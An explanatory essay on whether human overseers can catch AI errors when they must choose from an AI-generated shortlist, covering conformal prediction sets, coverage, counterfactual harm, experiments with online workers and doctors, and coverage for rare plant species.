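# Can people catch an AI's errors when they may only choose from its shortlist?

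## What a person can and cannot correct when an AI writes the list

Decision-support systems are programs that help people make judgements, such as which disease a patient has or whose fingerprint the police have found. Many propose a single answer. Others propose a shortlist, a few candidates taken from a much larger range of possible answers. A person, the overseer, then makes or approves the final decision and is responsible for correcting the AI when it is wrong. Doctors, fingerprint examiners, police officers and lawyers already work from shortlists, as do some people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves.

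Suppose a patient comes to a clinic with chest pain and shortness of breath. A program reads the notes and offers the doctor three diagnoses: heart attack, pneumonia and panic attack. But the patient has a blood clot in the lung. How the doctor can respond depends first on how the clinic has set up the software.

### Three powers and two kinds of error

If the doctor can only choose among the items, she can pick pneumonia over the program's top suggestion, but she cannot pick the clot, which is not on the list. If she can also reject every item, for instance with a button marked "none of these", she can keep a wrong diagnosis out of the record, but the patient still lacks a right one and somebody has more work to do. She can record the clot herself only if she can give an answer that is not on the list.

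Writers on oversight often use "override" for any power to reject, replace or reverse what an AI proposes in a given case. It helps to distinguish these powers, because different people may hold them. In a radiology example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, the radiologist overrides an output and changes the AI's report, a governance committee limits the AI to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends its use. Suspension protects later patients, but somebody still has to change the report for a patient whose scan the AI has already misread.

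A shortlist is enforced if the overseer must choose from it, and open if she may give an answer that isn't on it. A diagnostic list with a "none of these" button but no space to enter another diagnosis falls between the two.

The doctor can now go wrong in two ways. If the clot is on the list and she picks pneumonia, she makes an in-list error, which more time, better training or a second opinion might have prevented. If the clot is missing and she picks pneumonia, she makes an out-of-list error, which she might have avoided with an open list but could not avoid with an enforced one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) note in a footnote to *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* that when the true answer lies outside the set, "we know that the expert's prediction will be incorrect". A statistical rule sets the length of their shortlists, called prediction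 sets, and makes them longer when the AI is less certain.

### Counting the errors

Two numbers describe how an enforced shortlist performs. Coverage, written c, is the share of cases in which the right answer is on the list. The other number, p, is the overseer's accuracy in those cases. Where the right answer is missing her accuracy is zero, so those cases add nothing, and

accuracy = c × p.

If the right answer is on the list 95% of the time (c = 0.95) and the overseer picks it 90% of the time when it is there (p = 0.90), she gets an average of 85.5 out of 100 decisions right. She makes 9.5 in-list errors. The other 5 are out-of-list errors that no skill or care on her part could have prevented, so even a perfect overseer (p = 1) would get only 95 right.

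A longer list omits the right answer less often but leaves the expert with a harder choice, so c rises while p tends to fall. A list of every known disease, for example, has perfect coverage but gives the doctor no help. The enforced system in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is built around this trade-off. The following invented figures illustrate it.

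| Coverage c | Accuracy when the right answer is listed, p | Right decisions per 100 | In-list errors | Out-of-list errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 85.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 85.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 84.15 | 14.85 | 1 |

The shortest and middle-length lists produce the same accuracy, but the shortest produce twice as many errors that the overseer cannot correct. The longest lists nearly eliminate such errors but are slightly less accurate overall. A designer who looks only at accuracy would reject the longest lists and have no reason to prefer the middle ones to the shortest, so someone who cares whether a human can step in would also look at the last column.

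Average accuracy also doesn't show which patients are misdiagnosed. If a doctor would be right 80 times in 100 working alone, a list that brings her to 85.5 helps on average, but some of the five patients whose disease the list omits may be people she would have diagnosed correctly by herself. A case that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the shortlist is called a counterfactual harm. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) acknowledge that restricting a person's choices can cause this harm even when it raises average accuracy, and they aim to keep the harm below a rate that the user specifies.

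Their method of counting is simple if one assumes that a shorter list never hurts as long as it still contains the right answer. The harm is then the share of cases that the expert would get right alone but whose right answer the list omits. If this applies to two of the doctor's five, the list harms two patients in 100 and helps 7.5 others, for a net gain of 5.5. No experiment can verify the assumption, because nobody can watch the same doctor decide the same case both with and without the list. The paper advises caution about relying on the assumption where the stakes are high. Under a weaker assumption, which experiments can check, the list harms at least two patients in 100.

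### The objection and the reply

Part of the objection to shortlists is that an overseer who must choose from the list cannot correct an omission, and very often will not notice it. Three plausible diagnoses look like a complete set, and the record of a wrong choice from them looks like that of any other decision. The error may never be discovered later, either. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that in some settings people learn the right answers only while they are designing the system, not once it is in use.

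*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an account on which an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The doctor in the example may have self-control and fitting intentions, but she lacks causal power over the omitted diagnosis because she must choose from the list. If nothing indicates that the diagnosis is missing, she also lacks epistemic access.

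People who may add their own answers to an AI's list can correct its omissions, but they may still fail to notice them. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021), Harada, Katsukura and colleagues gave 22 doctors at a Japanese university hospital 16 written cases drawn from real patients. Half of the doctors also saw an AI's list of ten likely diagnoses. All the doctors had two minutes per case and could write down up to three diagnoses, on the list or off it. The researchers had picked eight cases in which the AI's list lacked the right diagnosis. On those eight, the doctors with the list were right 30.7% of the time and the doctors without it 38.6%. On the other eight, the figures were 84.1% with the list and 72.7% without. Both differences are consistent with doctors following the list whether or not it is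 right, but with eleven doctors in each group, neither was large enough to rule out chance.

A firmer pattern in the same numbers is that doctors who never saw a list also did far worse on the cases where the AI had failed, 38.6% against 72.7%. In this trial, at least, the AI tended to leave out the right diagnosis in cases that were also hard for doctors. That softens the objection a little, because doctors would have found fewer of the omitted answers alone. It also gives less reason to count on the overseer to make up for the AI's gaps.

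The objection also concerns blame. The clinic's file shows that the doctor chose pneumonia, but it may not show that she had no way to choose anything better. Writing about autonomous weapons in 2018, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that meaningful human control requires a system's behaviour to be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. The doctor does not meet this condition for the omitted diagnosis. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) brings the condition into the wider debate on human oversight. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which an operator stays responsible for the final decision while the system shapes the judgement by shifting attention and confidence.

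*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the human has no information beyond the AI's, full automation should be expected to give the best decisions, but a healthcare organisation may still keep a doctor in the loop for liability reasons. Part of the doctor's job is then to answer for the outcome, which is considerably less fair if she can only choose from the AI's list.

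Designers can, however, keep the AI's omissions below a rate they choose in advance. They test the AI on calibration data, which are past cases with known right answers, and make the lists long enough to reach the target. The five out-of-list errors in the worked example therefore reflect a rate that somebody chose. As Hullman and colleagues stress, that rate is an average over many cases and gives no assurance about an individual patient. The choice still matters for blame, because whoever settled on 95% understood the system and could influence it.

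### Why designers lock the list

Omissions would do less damage if people could leave the list when it was wrong, but the designers argue that people are poor judges of when to do so. Straitouri and colleagues argued in 2022 that if experts may choose answers outside the list, good performance depends on their learning when to do so, and the designer loses control of the error rate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives the same rationale.

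Even small lapses in judgement can make an open list less accurate than an enforced one. Accuracy with an open list is c × p′ + (1 − c) × q, where c is the list's coverage, p′ is the overseer's accuracy when the right answer is listed but she is free to choose another, and q is the share of missing answers that she finds herself. Suppose c is 0.95 and she finds half of the missing answers, a higher share than the doctors in the Japanese trial found. This adds 2.5 correct decisions per 100. But if she also leaves good lists often enough to lower her accuracy on them from 0.90 to 0.87, she loses 2.85 and ends up with 85.15, below the enforced list's 85.5. Because the right answer is nearly always listed, a small drop in accuracy on good lists can outweigh a large improvement on bad ones. At a coverage of 0.80, finding half of the missing answers would add ten correct decisions per 100, and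 the case for locking the list would be much weaker.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez asked online workers to label photographs with the help of an AI's shortlist. As the researchers had feared, workers who could answer outside the list missed more correct answers that were on it than they supplied when it left them out. They also scored lower overall than workers who had to choose from the list. This result may not apply to specialists such as doctors, who can examine the patient or order a test. Research on enforced lists has continued, and in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025), several experts must each pick from a set.

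In a footnote to the 2022 paper, the designers compare their system to the automatic controls that restrict a pilot's choices in normal flight, and add that in extreme circumstances the expert should still be able to "essentially switch off the system". This is sensible, but it is in tension with the reason for enforcing the list. To use the switch well, the expert must recognise when to distrust the list, and the design assumes she is bad at this. A pilot can tell from her instruments and the view through the windscreen that something is wrong, but a doctor with three plausible diagnoses may have no comparable signal.

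### Six questions about any shortlist

How much the objection weighs against a particular shortlist depends on facts about its use, which six questions bring out.

1. Who writes the list? Usually the AI does, but *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a design in which the person proposes a set first and an algorithm combines it with the AI's, under a limit on counterfactual harm.

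2. May the person leave it? The answer in the manual can differ from the answer at work. A doctor who may type in her own diagnosis, but whose managers count the patients she sees per hour, pays for each departure from the list.

3. How often is the right answer missing? The 5% in the worked example is a designer's target. In *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, a study of an earlier history-taking program called AI Monshin, the correct diagnosis appeared on only half of the program's top-ten lists.

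4. What do people do then? Hullman and colleagues recount that some users form their own answer and then look for it on the list, while others read the list first and consider only what is there. An omission has a fair chance of surprising the former and very little of surprising the latter.

5. How does the omission come to light? Occasionally the list gives itself away. A prediction set can come out empty, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then let the person choose from every possible answer. Otherwise somebody must learn the truth later, or check an audit sample, a random selection of cases or discarded items that people examine without relying on the shortlist.

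6. Who is answerable? The candidates include the developer who set the coverage, the organisation that decided to enforce the list, and the overseer whose name is on the decision.

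## Labelling blurred photographs from an enforced list

The designers' case for making people choose from the list rests largely on one experiment, in which online workers named the objects in blurred photographs. Earlier evidence came from simulated experts. In 2022, Straitouri and colleagues used records of people's unaided mistakes to estimate how the same people would choose from a shorter list, and projected that an expert would make about 80% fewer errors with their system. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then ran the experiment with real people, using lists built by conformal prediction. This method turns the scores of any classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) into prediction sets that include the correct answer at a chosen rate.

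### How the program builds a list

For each photograph, the classifier gives every possible label a number between 0 and 1, roughly like a probability. Suppose a designer has 99 old photographs whose contents she knows and is willing to have 5% of future lists omit the right label. She proceeds in three steps.

1. She scores the old photographs. For each one she takes the number that the classifier gave to the right label and subtracts it from 1. If the classifier gave the right label 0.97, the score is 0.03. If it gave the right label only 0.08, the score is 0.92. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
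2. She sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 95th as her cut-off. Let's say it is 0.90.
3. For each new photograph, the program scores every label in the same way and lists all those that score no higher than the cut-off.

With a cut-off of 0.90, the list includes every label that the classifier scores at 0.10 or higher. If the classifier gives a blurred photograph 0.55 for elephant, 0.25 for bear, 0.12 for dog and very little for anything else, the list contains elephant, bear and dog. If it gives elephant 0.97, the list contains only elephant. The list is therefore longer when the classifier is less sure.

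To find the position of the cut-off, the designer multiplies m + 1 by 1 − α and rounds up, where m is the number of calibration cases and α is the tolerated miss rate. Here the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95.

### Why 95 lists in 100 contain the right label

The proof assumes only that the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. If the designer also knew the new photograph's correct label, she could work out its score and rank all 100 scores. Because the photographs all come from the same source, the new one's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places.

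The new photograph's right label is on the list if its score is no higher than the 95th smallest of the 99 old scores. This happens when at most 94 old scores lie below it, so that it ranks among the first 95 of 100, which has a 95% chance. If some scores are tied, the chance can only go up. For other numbers of calibration cases, rounding can add a little, and the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(m + 1).

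The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor. A poor classifier gives many correct labels low numbers, which raises the cut-off and makes the lists longer. In the extreme case, every list contains nearly every label and is useless.

The 95% is an average over both new photographs and the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, but she draws only one set. If her 99 photographs happen to be easy, the cut-off will be too low, and for as long as she uses the system it will omit the right label more often than she planned. Straitouri and colleagues give the distribution of coverage across calibration sets. With 120 calibration cases and a 5% target error rate, coverage has a mean of about 95% and a standard deviation of about two percentage points. About one designer in twenty would have a system that omits the right label more than 8.5% of the time. With 1,000 calibration cases,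 the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 percentage points.

A hospital that promises 95% coverage based on 120 past patients can therefore expect only roughly 95%. It should also check the coverage again once the system is in use, because the proof doesn't apply if new patients differ from the past ones or if past cases were mislabelled. Even if overall coverage is exactly 95%, it can be much lower for rare conditions.

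### The experiment

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people through the research recruitment site Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. They used 1,200 photographs, each showing something from one of 16 everyday categories such as bear, clock and truck, with digital noise added to make them hard to read. The classifier was a standard image-recognition network. The researchers picked 120 of the photographs at random as calibration data. On the rest, the classifier's top guess was right 84.8% of the time. People working without a list were right 76.0% of the time.

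The AI alone was more accurate (84.8%) than people alone (76.0%). If only accuracy mattered, a person choosing from the AI's list would need to score above 84.8% to be worth including.

With 120 calibration cases there are only 120 different cut-offs, so the researchers worked out every list that any cut-off could produce for each photograph and spread the resulting questions over 715 questionnaires. Participants gave 194,407 answers to these multiple-choice questions, each shown with its photograph. Because participants had answered every possible question, the researchers could look up how people would have done under any cut-off, instead of fixing a miss rate in advance and testing only that.

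When a shorter and a longer list both contained the right label, people were more accurate with the shorter one, as long as the photographs were not too easy. This result directly supports half of the reasoning behind enforced lists.

The experiment also compared an enforced version of the question, in which participants could choose only from the listed labels, with an open version that added an "Other" option for picking any label outside the list. The open version follows a 2022 proposal by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller. The enforced version gave higher accuracy at every miss rate at which the system was competitive.

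### Why the "Other" button did not help

The researchers' explanation is the count mentioned earlier. People who could leave the list got more listed labels wrong than they supplied missing ones.

The count alone doesn't show that the open list is worse. People also choose wrong labels from enforced lists, so only the additional mistakes can be attributed to the "Other" button. In the earlier example, coverage is 95% and the overseer picks the right answer 90% of the time when it is listed, so she makes 9.5 in-list errors per 100 cases. If opening the list had no effect on those errors and let her find half of the five missing answers, she would rescue 2.5 cases and get 9.5 listed ones wrong. This is the same pattern as in the experiment, yet the open list would be better, with 88 right decisions against 85.5 with the enforced list.

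To explain the result, one would have to know how many listed answers people missed because "Other" was available. The comparison of overall accuracy doesn't depend on that number, and it favours the enforced version. It implies that allowing "Other" lost more correct answers than it gained, but it doesn't show why. People may have distrusted good lists, or taken less care over them when they could choose "Other". A designer would want to know which, since better instructions might reduce distrust.

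### A miss rate chosen for accuracy

The 5% miss rate in the clinic example sounded like a safety limit, a rate that somebody judged tolerable. In the photograph experiment, the researchers looked for the miss rate that made people most accurate. Their search method tries different cut-offs on successive cases and uses each answer to infer results for cut-offs it did not try. If a person fails with a list that contains the right label, the method assumes that she would also have failed with a longer one. The search comes to favour the cut-off that gives the most right answers, regardless of how often its lists omit the right label.

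The simple guarantee requires the designer to choose the miss rate without looking at the calibration data. Straitouri and colleagues tune the rate on those data and acknowledge that they therefore can't rely on the guarantee, although they found that the best rate hardly varied from one calibration set to another.

It also has a downside for the people the decisions are about, as an example from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* shows. The paper uses abstract labels, but they can stand for three diseases, A, B and C. Among patients with a certain set of symptoms, 40% have A, 35% have B and 25% have C. When a patient has A, the doctor picks each disease a third of the time. When a patient has B or C, she picks the correct disease 60% of the time and A 40% of the time. The table gives her accuracy with different enforced lists.

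| Enforced list | Share of patients whose disease is listed | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% |
| A, B | 75% | 41% |
| A, B, C | 100% | 49% |
| B, C | 60% | 60% |

The best list leaves out A, the most likely disease. When a patient has B or C, the doctor's only mistake is to pick A, so she diagnoses all of those patients correctly once A is off the list. But she then misdiagnoses every patient with A, who make up 40 of every 100 patients. With no list, she would have diagnosed about 13 of those 40 correctly.

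Conformal prediction would not produce this list, because it always adds labels in order of the classifier's confidence. The researchers found it by trying every possible list, which soon becomes impractical as the number of labels grows. Their faster algorithm can skip labels that confuse people, but it always starts with the classifier's top label, so here it would list all three diseases. A designer who cared only about accuracy, and had few enough diseases to try every list, would still choose B and C, so every patient with A would be misdiagnosed in exchange for more accurate diagnoses of the others.

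### Online workers and doctors

The participants were not specialists, which affects the comparison between open and enforced lists in both directions. They knew all 16 categories, so any of them could think of a label missing from the list. A doctor has thousands of diseases to consider and may never think of a rare one. In this respect the experiment favoured open lists, but participants still did better with enforced ones.

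In one respect, the experiment put open lists at a disadvantage. Participants saw only the photograph given to the classifier, so they had little information to add. A doctor who has examined the patient may know things that were not in the program's input, which gives her better grounds for choosing an answer outside its list.

Wrong answers also had no consequences, and the researchers knew every right answer in advance, so they could count the omissions exactly. An organisation that uses such lists in real work often learns the right answer late or not at all, so it would have to find the right answers for a sample of cases before it could repeat the comparison on its own staff. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez note that they studied one task on one set of pictures, and they call for trials with specialists such as doctors.

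### Empty lists and silent omissions

The rule that builds the lists can return an empty one. If the cut-off is 0.60, a label needs a score of at least 0.40 from the classifier, and for a very blurred photograph no label may reach that. In both versions of the experiment, the participant could then choose from all 16 labels. An empty list omits the right label, but the participant can see that the program has failed and can still choose that label. The list prevents a correct answer only when it contains some labels but not the right one. The list gives no sign of that omission, because a list of bear and dog looks the same whether the photograph shows a dog or an elephant.

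Silent omissions, where a list has labels but not the right one, can occur for at most 15.2% of the photographs, because every non-empty list includes the classifier's top guess and that guess was wrong for only 15.2% of them. At a miss rate of 30%, at least 14.8 of every 30 omissions must therefore be empty lists. The comparison covers miss rates up to 50%, and across much of that range a large share of the misses left the participant without the program's help but still free to choose.

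This makes high miss rates less alarming than they look in this experiment. However, a system with a 5% miss rate may produce hardly any empty lists, so nearly all of its omissions would be silent. Lowering the miss rate reduces the number of omissions, but the ones left are those that people are least likely to notice.

Some designs avoid empty lists by always including the AI's top guess, as Straitouri and colleagues do in their paper on counterfactual harm. This keeps the mathematics simple, but where the other rule would have returned an empty list and let the person choose freely, this rule returns a single label. The person can then only confirm the AI's choice.

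### Limiting the harm that omissions do

Coverage counts every omission of the correct label, even when the person would have got the case wrong without the list. The harm paper's guarantee is more useful because it limits counterfactual harm, and so limits omissions in cases the person would have got right without the list, which are the ones that the objection to enforced lists is about.

To put counterfactual harm in symbols, write R = 1 if the person would be right alone and R = 0 if not, and write L = 1 if she would be right with the list and L = 0 if not. The harm in a case is

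h = max(0, R − L).

If the list helps her, the harm is 0 rather than −1, so benefits in some cases cannot cancel out harms in others. The average of h over all cases is the share in which the system turns a right decision into a wrong one.

Nobody observes both R and L for the same person and the same case, so the paper relies on the assumption, mentioned earlier, that a shorter list never hurts as long as it still contains the right answer. It calls this counterfactual monotonicity. More exactly, if a person would succeed with one list, she would also succeed with any shorter list drawn from it that keeps the right answer, with everything else about her and the case unchanged. Working alone is the same as choosing from a list of every possible answer. So anyone who is right alone would also be right with any shorter list that contains the right answer, and the list can harm her only by omitting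 it. The formula becomes

h = 1 if she is right alone and the right answer is not on the list, and h = 0 otherwise.

A designer can calculate this harm without showing a list to anybody. She needs past cases with known right answers, the answers people gave unaided, and the lists the program would have produced. An earlier definition by Richens and colleagues compared the decisions people make with the system to how they would have done without it. Straitouri and colleagues point out that this would require deploying the system, and perhaps doing harm, to measure the harm.

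### What the assumption leaves out

The formula counts every list that contains the right answer as harmless. Suppose a doctor would have diagnosed a blood clot on her own, but the program lists heart attack first and the clot third, and she is swayed into picking heart attack. The formula would count no harm, even though the list led her to the wrong diagnosis. This case is plausible, because people do sometimes follow a machine's confident answer against their own judgement.

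Experiments can't rule out such harm, for the reason given earlier. Giving one group of doctors a shorter list and another group a longer one only compares the groups' averages. If the shorter list leads four doctors in ten to the right answer and two others away from it, the number who are right rises by two, even though the list has harmed the patients of the two it misled.

The paper therefore offers a weaker assumption about averages, which researchers can test by assigning lists at random. Under this assumption, people are on average at least as likely to be right about any given case with a shorter list that contains the right answer as with a longer one. The photograph data broadly support this, except for very easy pictures. The researchers had too few answers per photograph to check each photograph separately, so they checked groups of similar difficulty.

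The weaker assumption gives only a range for the harm. In the earlier clinic example, the doctor working alone was right about 80 patients in 100, and the list omitted the right diagnosis for five. She would have diagnosed two of those five correctly by herself, so the list harms at least two patients. Of the 20 patients she would misdiagnose alone, 17 have their right diagnosis on the list. The assumption implies that she makes at most 17 mistakes with the list among all the patients whose diagnosis is listed. At worst, every one of those mistakes concerns a patient she would have diagnosed correctly by herself. With the two patients above, that makes at most 19 patients harmed in 100.

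The range is wide, and Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap was often large in their data too. An organisation that has watched its staff use the list can narrow the range. In the example, the doctor made 9.5 in-list errors with the list, and since harm requires an error, it can't affect more than 11.5 patients in 100. But a promise to keep the harm below 1% still depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can test.

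### How the harm limit works, and what it costs

To keep harm within a chosen limit, the designer collects past cases for which she has both the right answer and a person's unaided answer. For each possible cut-off, she counts the cases that the person got right but whose right answer the list would have omitted. She adds one to this count, divides by the number of cases plus one, and uses only cut-offs for which the result is no higher than her limit. The added one represents the next case, which the method treats as certain to be harmed by the list. Like the coverage guarantee, this guarantee holds on average and assumes that the new case is of the same kind as the old ones.

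With 99 past cases, she can accept a cut-off that would have harmed up to four people if the limit is 5%, but none if it is 1%. With a strict limit, she therefore needs many past cases to keep the lists from growing longer than necessary. In tests by Straitouri and colleagues, the method tended to reject some cut-offs that would have met the limit, but it rejected fewer when it had more calibration data.

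The researchers tested the method on two sets of answers about the same kind of photographs. One contained 32,431 answers that 145 people had given without lists, so the researchers used a formula to estimate how those people would have chosen from lists. The other contained the 194,407 answers from the large experiment. The estimates differed somewhat from people's actual choices, but both sets showed the same pattern.

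Every system that ever left a label off a list caused some harm, so the only way to avoid harm completely was to list every label, which gives the person no help. On the harder photographs, there was a trade-off between improving accuracy and limiting harm, and the systems that made people most accurate exceeded a 1% limit on harm. The trade-off almost disappeared on two sets of clearer photographs, which people working alone labelled correctly 86% and 90% of the time.

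On the harder photographs, the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy harmed people in close to 1% of cases, meaning that people lost about one right answer per 100 photographs. A 5% limit on harm would not have ruled these cut-offs out. This is a good trade-off for labelling pictures. In a clinic, it depends on what the wrong answer does to the patient, which the measure doesn't capture because it counts all wrong answers as equally bad. The researchers also warn that a low average may hide higher harm to particular demographic groups.

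The method is also hard to maintain in practice, because it depends on answers that people gave without the list, and staff stop producing these once an organisation makes the list compulsory. If doctors become better or worse at unaided diagnosis, the old answers no longer reflect their ability. To keep the limit accurate, the organisation would have to set aside some cases in which people decide before they see the list.

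### Replies, and evidence from professionals

The evidence about specialists is thinner and mostly concerns whether lists help, rather than how much harm is done when the right answer is missing. Straitouri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Levy and colleagues of clinical text annotation, in which medical experts match phrases in patients' notes to a large catalogue of concepts. Levy and colleagues concluded that recommending several options may give better overall accuracy than recommending one. The harm paper cites Jain and colleagues, who found in the same year that doctors and nurses improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases when they used a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions. This is encouraging, but a count of improved diagnoses doesn't show how many correct ones the tool led clinicians to abandon, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if they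 had to choose from the list.

Newer research mostly extends the photograph work rather than testing it. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* presents a method that uses the prediction sets to choose which members of a group should label each image, then combines their answers. In simulations based on real people's answers, the method came close to the best possible choice of people and improved accuracy. A group can correct a member's mistake when the right answer is on the list, but if everyone must choose from the same list, nobody can supply an answer it omits.

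In a reply, Hullman and colleagues argue that nobody has settled how a person ought to use a prediction set. A doctor who reads that 95% of lists contain the right diagnosis doesn't learn how likely each diagnosis on a particular list is, or how likely that list is to have missed the right one. Two sensible doctors could therefore treat the same list differently without either misusing it. This could also explain the poor results of the "Other" button, since people had little information for deciding whether to press it. Designers may see this as another reason to lock the list, but it could equally be a reason to show people the classifier's numbers for each label, so they can weigh them against their own judgement.

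To settle the question for doctors, an experiment would have to compare enforced and open lists on patients whose diagnoses the researchers later confirmed, and record what the doctors thought before they saw a list. Such an experiment would be expensive. The photograph experiment cost £7,150 without employing any specialists, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez name expense as an obstacle to running one of the same size with experts.

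## Rare plants and the limits of an average guarantee

The photograph experiment used 16 categories that every participant knew. Pl@ntNet, a phone app that identifies plants, covers far more species than most of its users could name. A user uploads a photograph, and the app lists a few species for her to compare with the plant. Shortlists suit this task because an amateur who couldn't name a plant unaided can often recognise it among a few pictures.

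People photograph daisies much more often than endangered orchids, so the app has thousands of pictures of some species and only a handful of others. Diseases also range from common to rare. An average over all cases mostly reflects how the lists perform on the common ones.

### How 95% coverage can leave out most rare plants

Suppose 95% of uploaded photographs show common species, and the lists contain the right species for 98% of them. The other 5% show rare species, and the lists contain the right one for only 38% of those. Overall coverage is

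0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.931 + 0.019 = 0.95.

The app's lists include the right species in exactly 95% of 1,000 photographs, which meets the target. They omit it in 19 of the 950 photographs of common plants and 31 of the 50 photographs of rare ones, so rare species account for 5% of the photographs but 62% of the omissions. Lists that always included the right common species could omit every rare one and still meet the target.

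Statisticians therefore distinguish several kinds of coverage. In the formulas below, X is the photograph, Y is the correct species, C(X) is the list and α is the tolerated miss rate.

- Marginal coverage is an average over all cases: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α. Conformal prediction guarantees this, and the app in the example has it.
- Class-conditional coverage has to reach the target for each right answer separately: P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every species y. The app would need to list each rare orchid for 95% of the photographs that show it.
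- Fully conditional coverage has to reach the target for each individual input: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every photograph x. Someone who uploads one particular blurred picture of a leaf would have a 95% chance of a list with the right species on it.

### Lists for 1,081 species

In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) used the standard method to build lists for a Pl@ntNet photograph collection of 1,081 species, aiming for 90% coverage. The lists averaged 1.57 species and contained the right one for 90.7% of photographs. For 421 of the species, however, they contained the right name no more than half the time.

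Rare plants can be left off the shortlist because the standard method applies one cut-off to every species. A classifier trained on few pictures of a plant tends to give it a score near zero, even when the photograph shows that plant. If a common species looks similar, the classifier gives nearly all the weight to the common one, and the rare one falls below the cut-off.

An obvious remedy is to calibrate each species on its own photographs, so that a species with low numbers gets a more generous cut-off. This guarantees class-conditional coverage, but the lists then averaged 780 species, because a species with too few calibration photographs has to go on every list. With a 90% target and eight photographs, for example, the cut-off is the score at position 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, and there is no ninth score. A species needs at least nine calibration photographs to avoid this, or 19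 if the target is 95%. In the Pl@ntNet data, 105 species had none.

Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. The simpler one scores each species by dividing the classifier's number for it by its share of the training pictures. Suppose the classifier gives 0.60 to a daisy that makes up 2% of the pictures and 0.03 to a rare relative that makes up 0.01%. The daisy scores 0.60 ÷ 0.02 = 30 and its relative 0.03 ÷ 0.0001 = 300, so the rare plant now comes ahead of the daisy for a place on the list. The designer sets a single cut-off for these scores in the usual way, which preserves the overall guarantee. The other compromise sets each species' cut-off somewhere between the one calculated for that species alone and the one shared by all species.

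| Method (target 90%) | Average list length | Species listed no more than half the time | Coverage over all photographs | Average of the species' coverages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all species | 1.57 | 421 | 90.7% | 52.5% |
| A separate cut-off for each species | 780 | 0 | 91.2% | 97.6% |
| One cut-off, scores adjusted for rarity | 2.57 | 180 | 90.2% | 75.5% |
| A mixture of both cut-offs | 7.58 | about 106 | 90.8% | 85.6% |

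All four methods have nearly the same overall coverage, so a designer who checked only that figure would see no difference between lists that usually omit 421 species and lists that usually omit 180. The second kind is only one name longer on average.

The adjusted score can still miss rare species. *Abeliophyllum distichum*, an endangered shrub, had four example pictures, and neither the standard lists nor the adjusted ones included it for any test photograph that showed it. Only the lists with a separate cut-off for each species included it, and they named about 784 species each. The adjustment can also drop the classifier's top guess from the list, which the standard method does only when the list is empty. The mixture of cut-offs guarantees 80% coverage instead of 90%, although its coverage in these tests stayed at about 90%.

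The counts for individual species are rough because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test photographs. The researchers repeated the work on a smaller set of species with 100 test photographs each and found similar averages. The problem was much milder on iNaturalist, a collection with 8,142 species. Standard lists averaged 10.9 species and contained the right name no more than half the time for 5.8% of species. The adjusted score reduced that share to 4.2% with lists averaging 11.3 species, while separate cut-offs produced lists of 7,430.

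A designer may also decide that some omissions matter more than others. Ding and colleagues gave extra weight to 33 at-risk species in the Pl@ntNet data. The lists then included those species more often, became slightly longer, and covered the other species about as well as before. The weights make this choice explicit, and conservationists are better placed to make it than the people who train the classifier.

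*Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) shows how a designer can guarantee the average of the species' coverages. The method counts every species equally when it sets the cut-off, however many photographs each one has, and treats a species with no calibration photographs as if its score were infinite. If such species carry more total weight than the tolerated miss rate, every list has to contain every species. In the Pl@ntNet data they make up 105 of 1,081 species, or 9.7%, just under a 10% miss rate. With a 5% miss rate, every list would contain all 1,081 species and be useless. The designer may reduce the weight of the species without calibration photographs after seeing which they are, but the guarantee then gives them little or no protection. Setting cut-offs for them in some other way is still a research problem, and it is the subject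 of *Predicted Class Correction* (2026).

### Why nobody can promise 95% to each individual

Even class-conditional coverage is an average over all photographs of one species. A patient given a list of possible diagnoses would rather know how reliable it is for someone with her age, history and symptoms. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If the doctor's predictions have 95% marginal coverage, they could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older ones.

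No method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual, whatever the population is like, and still make useful predictions. Vovk proved this in 2012, as did Lei and Wasserman in 2014, and Barber and colleagues restate it for predicted ranges such as "10 to 15 points lower". A method with such a guarantee would have to give ranges of infinite average width. Similarly, a shortlist would have to include nearly every possible answer.

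This is because a detailed enough description fits only one patient, so the calibration data contain nobody exactly like her. Doctors get round this by assuming that similar patients have similar diseases. A guarantee that holds for every possible population can't rely on that assumption, because it must still hold if this patient is an exception.

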